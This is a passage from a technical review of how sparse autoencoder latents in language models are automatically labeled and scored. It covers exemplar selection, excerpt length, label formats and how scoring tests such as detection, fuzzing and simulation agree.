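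For the Dart latent from the previous section, a text based on the trained explainer's label produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 recorded on Neuronpedia. Another latent, in Llama 3.1 8B, responds to "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labeled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence full of such verbs produced no activation. The trained explainer's label mentioned film titles with "Hates", and a text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

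The training rewards labels that name a strong trigger, even if they describe the latent's effect on the model's output less well. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per latent, generative accuracy rose, but the labels matched that effect less closely. The labels still helped people. Three annotators used them to pick which of two similar texts activates a latent, and were right on average 43.7 times out of 50, compared with 37.3 with GPT-5's labels and 31 with Neuronpedia's default labels.

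None of these projects directly reports the share of latents left unlabeled. The closest measure is a pass-or-fail test that He and colleagues ran on 300 new latents per layer. A model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the fitting sentences activate the latent more on average. The table shows the percentage of latents whose label fails.

| Model and layer | Default label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Trained explainer |
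|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 37 | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 30 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 51 | 39 | 37 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 44 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 33 | 27 | 27 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 62 | 58 | 53 | 49 |

On average, 43 percent of the default labels fail, compared with 29 percent of GPT-5's labels and 27 percent of the trained explainer's. A stronger model that reads the exemplars once can therefore achieve most of the improvement. Training lowers the failure rate by about 3 more points, mainly in three of the six layers. This is still notable because the trained explainers have 8 to 27 billion parameters and never see an exemplar.

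The net change understates how many latents switch from failing to passing, because others switch the other way. For layer 15 of Llama, He and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.0 points for the trained explainer's lead of 4.7 points over GPT-5. If $p_+$ is the share of latents that pass only with the trained explainer's label and $p_-$ the share that pass only with GPT-5's, then

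$$p_+ - p_- = 0.047, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{p_+ + p_- - (p_+ - p_-)^2}{300}} \approx \frac{0.090 - 0.003}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.022$$

This gives a $p_+$ of about 10 percent and a $p_-$ of about 5 percent. The trained explainer found a passing label for roughly a quarter of the latents on which GPT-5 failed. About 27 percent of all latents failed with both explainers. The same calculation against the default labels gives 22 percent gained and 3 percent lost. Some of these switches are surely due to chance, since each verdict depends on only ten sentences.

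The test is also lenient. Most latents are inactive on unrelated text, so a label usually fails only if none of its five sentences activates the latent. But a latent that needs a long passage or unusual formatting could fail even with a perfect label, because the model writes only single sentences.

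## How many example texts the explainer sees, and which ones

Most explainers work only from a latent's example texts, so even a very capable model will miss a pattern that doesn't appear in them. Whoever runs the pipeline decides how many examples to use, how long each one is, and whether to pick the texts that activate the latent most strongly or a broader sample. Paulo and colleagues varied these choices one at a time, using the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 latents and the 70B Llama as both explainer and scorer.

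### The number of exemplars

The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 exemplars, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Many labels score close to the median, so even these small differences can change how many pass. With 40 exemplars, the standard setting, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86, which puts about 47 percent of labels below a pass mark of 0.75. If cutting the exemplars to 10 lowers every score by as much as it lowers the median, the share below the mark, and therefore counted as unlabeled, rises to about 55 percent. The drop from 40 to 60 exemplars is about the size of the sampling error of a median over some 500 latents, so it doesn't show that extra exemplars lower scores.

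More exemplars help because a small sample can miss part of what a latent responds to. Suppose a second meaning of a word accounts for 5 percent of the texts that activate a latent. A random set of 10 exemplars misses that meaning with a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or 60 percent. With 40 exemplars, the probability is 13 percent. But in a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts, a label that omits the second meaning leads to about 5 errors, which lowers accuracy by only 0.025. That may be why the gains from adding exemplars are small and soon level off.

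Paulo and colleagues limit their finding of a plateau to the explainer they used, and a stronger model might get more out of 200 exemplars. Forty exemplars of 32 tokens come to only 1,280 tokens, but recent pipelines often use far fewer exemplars. Van der Ben and colleagues write labels from ten excerpts per latent, and Meng and colleagues keep at most 12.

### Strong activations or a broad sample

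Top sampling takes the 40 activating excerpts with the highest peak activation. Random sampling draws 40 from all the activating excerpts. Quantile sampling sorts the excerpts by peak activation, divides them into equal groups and draws the same number from each, so weak, medium and strong activations all appear.

The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with top exemplars, 0.76 with random ones and 0.77 with quantile sampling. The last two hardly differ, as expected, because a random sample already spreads fairly evenly over the quantiles. EleutherAI had seen the same tendency in GPT-2. It also tried drawing 20 or 40 exemplars at random from the 200 strongest, and concluded that labels written from the strongest exemplars are too narrow.

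At a pass mark of 0.75, these medians mean that top exemplars leave more than half of the latents unlabeled and the other two methods leave less than half. A broad sample is therefore the better default, but it isn't better for every latent. Paulo and colleagues describe two latents for which the methods give opposite results.

| Latent | Exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
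| "Buffer" | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explainer used the top exemplars to label the first latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, whether in chemistry, computing or the physical world. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television character), and the explainer added these to the label.

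For the second latent, the top exemplars produced a label about food, including leftovers and the pleasure of eating. The wider sample produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity.

With a pass mark of 0.75 on detection, the buffer latent goes unlabeled when the explainer sees top exemplars, and the food latent goes unlabeled when it sees the wider sample. The unlabeled share of this pair is 50 percent either way. On fuzzing, both buffer labels pass, so top exemplars leave neither latent unlabeled, while the wider sample still leaves the food latent unlabeled. If the pipeline wrote a label from each sample and kept the better one, both latents would pass both tests.

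The scores suggest that the food latent's failure came from the explainer rather than from noise among the latent's weak activations. The test draws 10 activating excerpts from each tenth of the activation range. A detection score of 0.89 on 200 excerpts means that the scorer recognized at least 78 of the 100 activating ones from the food label, so at least 28 of the 50 weaker ones fit it. A random set of 40 exemplars would typically contain about 30 that fit. The explainer probably relied on the marked words and missed the topic of the surrounding text. In both cases, the latent had a describable pattern, and changing only the exemplars got it labeled.

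### How a narrow label can pass

The buffer label from top exemplars accurately describes the texts it came from, but it fails on the weaker activations. If the scorer rejected all 100 non-activating excerpts, a detection score of 0.74 means it recognized only 48 of the 100 activating ones.

In the data of Paulo and colleagues, labels from top exemplars tend to be better at ruling out non-activating text, but their accuracy drops more steeply as activations get weaker. The penalty for a narrow label therefore depends on how many weak activations the test includes. For example, a label might match every excerpt in the top fifth of the activation range, none below it, and no non-activating text. On a test with 100 activating excerpts spread evenly across the range and 100 non-activating ones, it gets 20 of the activating excerpts and all of the non-activating ones right, for an accuracy of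 0.60. If the test takes its activating excerpts only from the top fifth, the same label scores 1.00.

A pipeline that uses top-activating excerpts for both the explainer and the scorer can produce a low unlabeled share even when its labels miss most of what the latents respond to. Such pipelines are still in use. For example, van der Ben and colleagues give their explainer only the highest-activating sequences, and the scorer in their detection test has to separate top-activating sequences from random ones. Including random text in the test doesn't solve the problem, because a typical latent is inactive on nearly all of it.

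The advantage of broad sampling is a little less impressive because the test favors it. EleutherAI points out that matching the explainer's excerpts to the scorer's should raise scores, and Paulo and colleagues test over the whole range of activations. Whether that is the right test depends on whether weak activations matter. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the pattern the latent seems to stand for, especially in smaller autoencoders. A researcher who only wants to know what a latent means when it is strongly active could reasonably prefer a label written from strongly activating excerpts.

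Zhuo and colleagues combine the two kinds of exemplars, giving their explainer the five strongest contexts and five drawn at random from the remaining activations. They found that top contexts are often very similar, which pushes the explainer toward whatever literal wording they share. They tell the explainer which group is which and that the random one is there to prevent overfitting to extreme cases. In principle this could have worked for both latents above, since the strong contexts would make the food pattern clear and the random ones might include "Buffy". But a meaning found in 10 percent of the activating texts would still be missing from the five random contexts 59 percent of the time.

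The mixture could also raise the unlabeled share. Under the prompt, the explainer must reject any hypothesis that a single example contradicts, and it may answer "Uninterpretable". If a latent has clean strong activations and noisy weak ones, an explainer that follows the prompt strictly would give that answer, even though it would have written a label from the top five examples alone. Zhuo and colleagues don't report labels from top contexts only, so the size of either effect is unknown.

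### Exemplars from a single corpus

Even a broad sample of activations covers only the texts in the corpus. The best-known warning about this predates sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it really encodes something far more complex. The same neuron can show different activation patterns in different corpora, so exemplars from only one corpus can be misleading.

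Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the corpora, which each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They stress that researchers should test a hypothesis about a neuron on more than one dataset.

The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of neurons. This is relevant to sparse autoencoders because, before ReLU, a latent's activation is a linear combination of the model's activations plus a constant. Training pushes latents toward sparse activity, which may make them less prone to the illusion than an arbitrary combination, but the BERT results don't show whether it does.

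Drawing the explainer's examples and the test excerpts from the same corpus can make the unlabeled share look too low. A label that covers only the part of a latent's pattern found in that corpus can score well, so the latent counts as labeled even though the label fails on other text.

One response is to use a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets. Each set of top texts came from at least two of those datasets, so a pattern shared across the set was less likely to be a quirk of one source. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

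Paulo and colleagues compared the Pile with their usual web data and found little difference, with median detection scores of 0.76 and 0.74. This suggests that the choice of corpus matters little for the average latent. The comparison doesn't test for the illusion, because that would require writing labels from one corpus and scoring them on another. Individual latents' scores can also change a lot while the median stays the same, and van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores even between two general web corpora.

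Larger autoencoders may be more prone to this problem. In the web sample, about 10 percent of the latents in a 16,000-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B activated fewer than 200 times, compared with 30 percent in the 131,000-latent one. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger autoencoder learned more latents specific to its training data. Example texts for such latents will be scarce in any other corpus.

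A model could also write the example texts, which would remove the need for a corpus. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text when given a direction in the original model's activation space. Its reward is the highest cosine similarity between that direction and the original model's activations on the text's last 16 tokens. For 89 percent of the autoencoder latents they tested, at least one text in a batch of eight activated the latent. For 30 percent, at least one text produced a stronger activation than the strongest found in the corpus.

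An explainer that read these generated texts nevertheless wrote worse labels than one that read excerpts from the corpus. De Schamphelaere and colleagues list the generated texts' lower variety as a limitation. This fits the results for top exemplars, where stronger activation also came with less variety and lower scores. Generated texts might still be useful for latents that a corpus rarely activates, although the method failed to activate 6.5 percent of the latents.

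### What a short excerpt leaves out

Gemma and similar models process text from left to right, so a latent's activation on a token can depend on anything earlier in the text. Paulo and colleagues record activations on passages of up to 256 tokens, then cut out a 32-token excerpt for each example, without regard to where the active token falls in it. The explainer therefore sees at most 31 of the earlier tokens that may have influenced the activation, when there can be as many as 255. If the active token is equally likely to be anywhere in the excerpt, the explainer sees 15 or 16 earlier tokens on average, perhaps a dozen words.

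A short excerpt is enough to identify a latent that responds to "so far". However, if a latent is active on "she" only when the text introduced the woman several sentences earlier, short excerpts would make it look like a latent for the word "she". That label would be too broad, and no explainer could correct it from those excerpts. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that short excerpts make latents with complex patterns harder to identify.

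The problem hardly shows in their fuzzing scores, whose median stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 across three excerpt lengths. This may be because few latents depend on distant text. But if the scorer is also given short excerpts, it can't check what a label says about earlier sentences, so it can't reward a correct one. Such a label might even score worse than the label "the word she".

Another of their figures suggests that distant text matters for a fair number of latents. In the larger autoencoder, 15 percent of latents never activated on 256-token passages, but only 5 percent never activated on 1,024-token passages, the length used in training. Some of the difference probably comes from latents that need a long run of text to activate. These latents count as inactive on shorter passages, and a 32-token excerpt would be unlikely to reveal what activates them.

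Zhuo and colleagues use 64-token windows. Meng and colleagues keep 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation. The judge that filters their latents is told to look for evidence close to that point and not to reward labels that only describe the topic of the sentence. This suits latents that respond to particular words, but it can exclude latents that track a topic or a style. Meng and colleagues also checked 200 latents by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top exemplars for 155 of them. If those exemplars were equally short, some of the 155 may have a pattern that only longer excerpts or weaker activations would reveal. Short windows are also a problem for dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens.

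### Texts that don't activate the latent

An explainer can't determine the limits of a pattern from activating exemplars alone. For example, every exemplar for the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" contains "stop", so the label "the word stop" fits all of them. A single non-activating excerpt about a bus stop would rule out that label.

Random non-activating text is unlikely to include a near miss, such as an excerpt that contains "stop" but doesn't activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1 percent of the data, which leaves a very wide variety of other text to sample. If one excerpt in 500 contains "stop", a random set of 20 has only about a 4 percent chance of including one. Otherwise, the explainer sees only unrelated text, such as recipes and football reports, on which it could have guessed the latent was inactive.

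Ma and colleagues therefore select negative sentences that are similar to the pattern but don't activate the latent. They found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that close negatives are more effective at proving them wrong. EleutherAI tried a related idea, taking counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. One such latent might respond to "stop" on road signs. But similar latents are sometimes active on the same text, which makes the supposed counterexample a genuine example, and EleutherAI's version didn't fully account for this.

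Close negatives, which are non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones, can raise or lower the unlabeled share. If the explainer is given them before it writes a label, they can help it narrow a label that would have been too broad to pass. If only the scorer is given them, labels that would have passed against random text fail, and the unlabeled share rises even though the latents and labels are the same. Close negatives don't help when a label is too narrow. If the label is "stop after don't", the explainer needs another activating example to show that the latent is also active after "won't".

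## What a short label can and cannot say

Even an explainer that finds the whole pattern must fit it into the kind of label its prompt specifies. The standard Delphi prompt, from Paulo and colleagues, includes "Keep your interpretations short and concise" and "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." It also discourages giving examples of the active tokens and allows the explainer to leave out excerpts that seem uninformative.

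These rules suit a latent with one trigger that has a common name. If a latent responds to two unrelated things, its label has to list both, and the explainer may treat excerpts with the rarer trigger as uninformative. A pattern with a condition or an exception needs an extra clause. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of color words in a political context, which covers "Green Party" but not "green apple". Some spelling patterns are easy to state briefly, but others are just sets of fragments. The best label that Choi and colleagues found for one neuron listed pieces such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", a kind of list that the Delphi prompt discourages.

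Short labels also tend to omit how strongly different texts activate a latent. This can lower a simulation score, but it will rarely make a label fail detection or fuzzing, where the scorer only answers yes or no. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared correct descriptions of 80 synthetic latents with descriptions that swapped the strong and medium activations. Yes-or-no scoring ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 latents, while a test in which a model ranks three excerpts by activation strength did so for all 80.

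The Delphi prompt discourages lists but doesn't forbid them. The better of the two labels for the "buffer" latent was 29 words long and used "or" to list separation, "buff" and "Buffy" as alternatives. A model that followed the prompt more strictly might have written a worse label.

### A latent with two triggers

Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Suppose that 60 percent of its activating excerpts mention Socrates and the other 40 percent mention Los Angeles. The label "mentions of Socrates" then has a recall of 0.60, meaning that it matches 60 percent of the activating excerpts. If it matches no non-activating excerpts, its balanced detection accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt) is

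$$\frac{0.60 + 1.00}{2} = 0.80$$

Although the label misses 40 percent of what activates the latent, the latent counts as labeled if the pass mark is 0.75, but not if it is 0.85. The label "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would score 1.00 and pass at both marks. An explainer might identify both triggers and still fail at 0.85 because it had to name just one.

A label that covers a share $p$ of the activating excerpts and raises no false alarms scores $(1 + p)/2$. If a latent has two triggers, a label for the more common one covers at least half the excerpts and so scores at least 0.75. Leaving out the other trigger can therefore make the label fail only if the pass mark is above 0.75. With three equally common triggers, a label for one of them scores 0.67.

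Real scorers make mistakes, which brings more latents close to the pass mark. If the scorer recognizes 90 percent of the excerpts that fit a label and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others, the Socrates label's score drops to 0.755 and the two-part label's score drops to 0.925.

An explainer that avoids lists might also write a label broad enough to cover both triggers, such as "names of famous people and places". This label matches every activating excerpt, so with a perfect scorer it scores higher than "mentions of Socrates" if fewer than 40 percent of the non-activating excerpts contain such a name. Ma and colleagues criticize automatic labels for being too broad and for ignoring multiple meanings. In cases like this one, the label is too broad because it doesn't state the two meanings separately.

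Generative accuracy doesn't penalize the missing trigger, because new texts about Socrates do activate the latent.

Latents like this one make it harder to tell whether the autoencoder or the labeler is at fault. Kim and colleagues' experts attributed most labeling failures to latents that activate on unrelated texts, and the Socrates latent would fit that description. Some of those latents might get a passing label if the label could have two parts. A looser label form can lower $U_{\min}$ from the first section, which a better explainer or better exemplars can't do.

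### Structured labels and several labels per latent

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write labels in a small formal language. A label can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category. It can also put these in sequence, restrict them to a context, or join them with "or". For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a latent that is active on times followed by "p.m." The researchers looked through thousands of latents by hand and extended the language until it could describe all of them.

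They then labeled 100 latents per layer from three autoencoders, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. The structured labels scored about as well as ordinary ones and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for labels from a Delphi-style prompt. "About as well" here allows for a deficit of up to 5 percent, which statistical tests confirmed for clarity on all three autoencoders but for detection only on the GPT-2 one.

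The structured labels were also more consistent. When given different samples of a latent's activating texts, the explainer wrote identical structured labels 33.6 percent of the time, but it never wrote identical labels with the Delphi-style prompt. Consistency is useful because even rewording a label can change its score.

These results don't show that the format gets more latents labeled. The format can express simple combinations, such as a latent that responds to clothing and to the name Ernest. But for latents with many unrelated triggers, the explainer often produced incoherent lists. One such label combined "by", an opening parenthesis, "last", "then" and an arrow under the heading of syntax. Boggust and colleagues say their language doesn't solve the problem of multiple meanings. Ma and colleagues were more positive about labels built from components, but they used a more elaborate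 explainer that revises its labels.

Another approach is to write several labels for each neuron or latent. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take about 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's or latent's activations and sort them by meaning into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each cluster. To test a label, a model writes texts that fit it. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), roughly the chance that one of these texts produces a higher activation than an ordinary text. The table compares these scores with those of an existing method that writes one label.

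| What the labels describe | Best of five labels | Mean of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The gain of 0.21 for GPT-2 XL neurons compares the best of five labels with a single label. Choosing the best of five raises the score even for random labels. When Kopf and colleagues used random labels from other neurons, the mean score was 0.52, but the best of five scored 0.65. The real labels clearly beat the random ones, so they contain information, but on average the five labels scored no better than the single label.

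Latents showed no gain even with the best of five labels. One reason may be that autoencoders have already separated many of the meanings that a neuron mixes. The five labels for a Gemma Scope latent also resembled each other more than those for the other models did, which suggests fewer distinct triggers. The scoring may also contribute, because the published formula gives no credit for ties and so would penalize latents that stay at zero on both kinds of text. That could explain why the Gemma Scope average fell below 0.5.

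The test also scores each label separately, so it can't show how much of a latent's activity the five cover together. A detection test on the combined label would be closer to the Socrates example, but Kopf and colleagues didn't run one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also clusters a neuron's activations by meaning, then refines each explanation using the measured activations. It reports that these explanations correlate significantly better with the true activations than single-pass labels do. This result is also for neurons, and the gain may come partly from the refinement.

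### Why not let labels be longer?

Extra words in a label can mislead people. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 GPT-2 latents and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each latent and one near miss that wouldn't. Participants did at least as well with the short structured labels as with ordinary ones on 9 of the 12 latents.

One latent is active on variants of "expected to". Its ordinary label also described the phrase as often indicating anticipation or prediction. A participant took this as a requirement and offered, as a near miss, a sentence that mentions "expected to" without anticipating anything, but it activated the latent strongly.

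Short labels sometimes hurt as well. Given "days of the week" as a category, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The longer label mentioned specific events, so people wrote fuller phrases, which worked better. The study included only latents that already had accurate labels in both formats, so it tests how usable labels are, not how many latents can get one.

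A second problem with long labels is that automatic tests give the explainer little reason to stop adding to them. Suppose a new clause matches a further share $g$ of the activating excerpts and a further share $f$ of the non-activating ones. Balanced accuracy then changes by

$$\frac{g - f}{2}$$

Random text rarely matches a specific clause, so $f$ is close to zero and almost any addition leaves the score without a noticeable drop. This includes a clause that fits only one odd exemplar, even though it won't raise the score on new excerpts.

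A latent might be active on twenty unrelated, equally common topics. A label that lists ten of them would have a recall of 0.50 and, with no false alarms, a score of 0.75. It could pass even though few people would say it helped them understand the latent. Allowing long labels can therefore reduce the unlabeled share by relaxing what counts as a description. Paulo and colleagues believe shorter labels are generally more useful. Their current scores don't account for length, but they plan to include it in future metrics. A long label can also lose points if the scorer can't apply its qualifications, as probably happened with the human experts' labels.

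Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance, the average share of an autoencoder's total activation that a latent contributes. Across more than 600 autoencoders, labels for the most dominant quarter of latents did slightly worse on the ranking test than labels for the rest. With these labels, the scorer put three excerpts in exactly the right order 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest (guessing would give about 17 percent). The gap remained when the researchers asked for longer explanations on 28 of the autoencoders, so short labels are probably not why dominant latents score worse. Longer labels could still have helped both groups, so length may still affect the unlabeled share.

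### Forcing a guess or allowing "Uninterpretable"

Zhuo and colleagues ask for even shorter labels than the Delphi prompt does, preferably two to six words, but they let the explainer decline to give one. The explainer must look for the "single common thread that explains every activation", and it rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

A latent with two triggers could easily go unlabeled under these rules. If its triggers are split 60 to 40, the chance that ten random contexts all show the same one is $0.6^{10} + 0.4^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent. The explainer would almost always see both and find no single concept that covers them. "Socrates or Los Angeles" is only four words, but nothing in the prompt suggests combining two concepts. An explainer that followed the prompt literally would answer "Uninterpretable", unless the tokens the latent promotes gave it a clearer answer. Under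 the Delphi prompt, the same latent would get a label, which might score 0.80.

Zhuo and colleagues do allow for mixed concepts when they name experts, the subnetworks within the language model they study. They generate each expert's name from the words in its latents' labels, using a separate prompt with an instruction to join unrelated themes with "and". This produced names such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". The prompt for single latents could include a similar instruction.

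They labeled up to 2,000 latents for each of 128 experts but don't report how many got the label "Uninterpretable", so their abstention rate can't be compared with the share of latents that fail under a prompt like Delphi's.

Whether abstention is a good idea depends on whether the label is tested afterwards. Zhuo and colleagues put labels into their descriptions of the experts without a scoring test, so a bad guess would introduce errors into those descriptions. Guessing is less risky when a test follows. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, three quarters of random labels had detection scores of 0.58 or lower, so a label unrelated to the latent will rarely reach a pass mark of 0.70. However, a forced guess is more likely to be vague than random, and a vague label has a better chance of passing.

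An explainer that is allowed to abstain may also be too cautious, and the test can't reveal this because withheld labels are never scored. Suppose an explainer would decline to label 200 of 1,000 latents, but its best guesses would pass for 40 of them. Allowing it to abstain then raises the unlabeled share by 4 percentage points. A pipeline could avoid this by asking for a best guess and a confidence rating for every latent, then scoring every label. Researchers could then also check whether the explainer's least confident labels are the ones that fail.

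## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

Most scoring tests measure how well a label predicts where its latent is active. Paulo and colleagues compared five of them on the same labels: simulation, detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal. (A sixth, intervention scoring, is for labels that describe a latent's effect on the model's output.) The tests often disagree about a label, so the choice of test affects which latents, and how many, count as unlabeled.

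### Simulation

Simulation has the scorer predict the latent's activation token by token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the score as a correlation over all tokens of all excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of excerpt $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the prediction, and the bars denote averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score about 0.

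Doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The scorer can therefore use a scale from 0 to 10 for a latent whose activations reach 130. The correlation would also be the same if every prediction were ten times too high, but labels rarely mention absolute strength anyway.

The choice of excerpts causes a more serious problem. Simulation takes a lot of compute and a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so researchers usually mix the strongest activating excerpts with some random ones. If the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is labeled "the word stop", a scorer will predict activity on every "stop". Those predictions are mostly right in the strongest excerpts, and random excerpts rarely contain the word, so the label scores well even though it is too broad. EleutherAI made this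 criticism of simulation in 2024.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how often this happens. They took neurons and other units from vision and language models, each with a concept that fit it, and changed the list of inputs the concept covers. They removed half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added random inputs to double the list and imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall after either change. When they sampled inputs uniformly, the correlation fell for more than 99 percent of units with either list. When half of the sampled inputs came from the top 0.2 percent of activations, it fell for 88 percent of units with the narrow list but only 60 percent with the broad one.

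### Detection and fuzzing

In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer judges five excerpts at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. In fuzzing, the answer should be 1 only if every marked token fits the label. One sample question in the fuzzing prompt has a label about American football positions. The correct answer for an excerpt about a "defensive end" is 0, because the marks also cover "to the".

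Both tests can use balanced accuracy as the score:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Pr\nolimits_{+}[\text{answer } 1] + \Pr\nolimits_{-}[\text{answer } 0]\bigr)$$

The first probability is over excerpts where 1 is correct, and the second is over the rest. When the two kinds of excerpt are equally common, as in the tests of Paulo and colleagues, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy.

Plain accuracy has a different baseline when a test uses unequal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, includes a detection-style test with 14 excerpts per latent. Two are among the strongest activations, two are sampled in proportion to activation, and ten are random. If the latent is inactive on all ten random excerpts, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71,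 so a useless label could reach a pass mark of 0.70.

Detection can't show whether a label identifies the right token. A latent might be active only on the commas in recipes, and the label "recipes" would still score well. Fuzzing is meant to catch this error, but whether it does depends on which tokens are incorrectly marked.

EleutherAI's 2024 version put the wrong marks on inactive tokens within activating excerpts. The scorer was very bad at detecting them, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia describes a version that marks random tokens in non-activating text instead. This is much easier, because the scorer can often reject an excerpt just because nothing in it fits the label. But this version no longer tests whether the label separates an active token from its neighbors.

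Neither test is good at catching broad labels if the non-activating excerpts are random. Suppose a latent is active on one excerpt in 1,000, and its label matches all of those excerpts and an equal number of others. Half of the label's matches are wrong, but it matches only about one in 1,000 of the non-activating excerpts. With a perfect scorer, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.999) = 0.9995$$

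In a test with 100 random non-activating excerpts, this label has a 90 percent chance of making no mistakes at all.

The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of a label's matches that are correct), would drop from 1 to 0.67 for the same label. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same contrast. When the description became too broad, balanced accuracy fell for 54 percent of units and F1 fell for nearly all of them, so they recommend F1 and ordinary correlation over balanced accuracy. But F1 has to reflect how rare the latent really is. Finding 100 activating excerpts at a rate of one in 1,000 means sampling about 100,000 excerpts, far too many for a language model to judge for every latent.

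### Embedding and surprisal

Embedding scoring doesn't involve any answers from a language model. An embedding model converts the label and each excerpt into vectors, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each excerpt's value, $u(x)$, is the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's. The score is the AUC, in this case the chance that a random activating excerpt $x_+$ has a higher value than a random non-activating one $x_-$, with ties counted as half:

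$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr[u(x_+) > u(x_-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[u(x_+) = u(x_-)]$$

Guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion didn't score significantly better.

Surprisal scoring uses the same formula with a different $u(x)$. The scorer is a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to continue text. It calculates how probable the excerpt is after the label $\ell$, and how probable it is after a fixed placeholder $\ell_0$, "Various unrelated sentences":

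$$u(x) = \log p(x \mid \ell) - \log p(x \mid \ell_0)$$

A good label should make activating excerpts easier to predict and do less for other text.

Both tests suit labels about topics better than labels about particular words. A label that identifies the word "plus" can make that one token easier to predict, but it does little for the other 30 or so tokens in the excerpt. A label about banking can help with many of them. Similarly, an embedding mostly reflects what an excerpt is about, so a conjunction in the middle hardly affects it.

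A pass mark chosen for one score may not suit another, even though detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal scores all have a chance level of 0.5. At a mark of 0.70, about 33 percent of the 70B Llama's labels fail fuzzing and 41 percent fail detection, by the earlier estimates. The same calculation for embedding, with a median of 0.67 and quartiles of 0.57 and 0.80, gives 56 percent. The median simulation score for this explainer is only 0.29, so almost every label would fail at 0.70.

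### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues used all five tests to score 800 labels for the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 latents. The table shows the rank correlations, which measure how closely two tests agree on the order of the labels.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
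| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing both depend on identifying the active tokens, and their scores agree fairly well. Embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on the whole excerpt, agree even better. Detection also uses whole excerpts, but its scorer can look for particular words, which may be why its scores correlate well with those from both fuzzing and embedding.

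Simulation has the lowest average correlation with the other tests in the figures Paulo and colleagues report (0.41, compared with 0.47 for surprisal). They nevertheless say that surprisal correlates least and probably needs a better setup.

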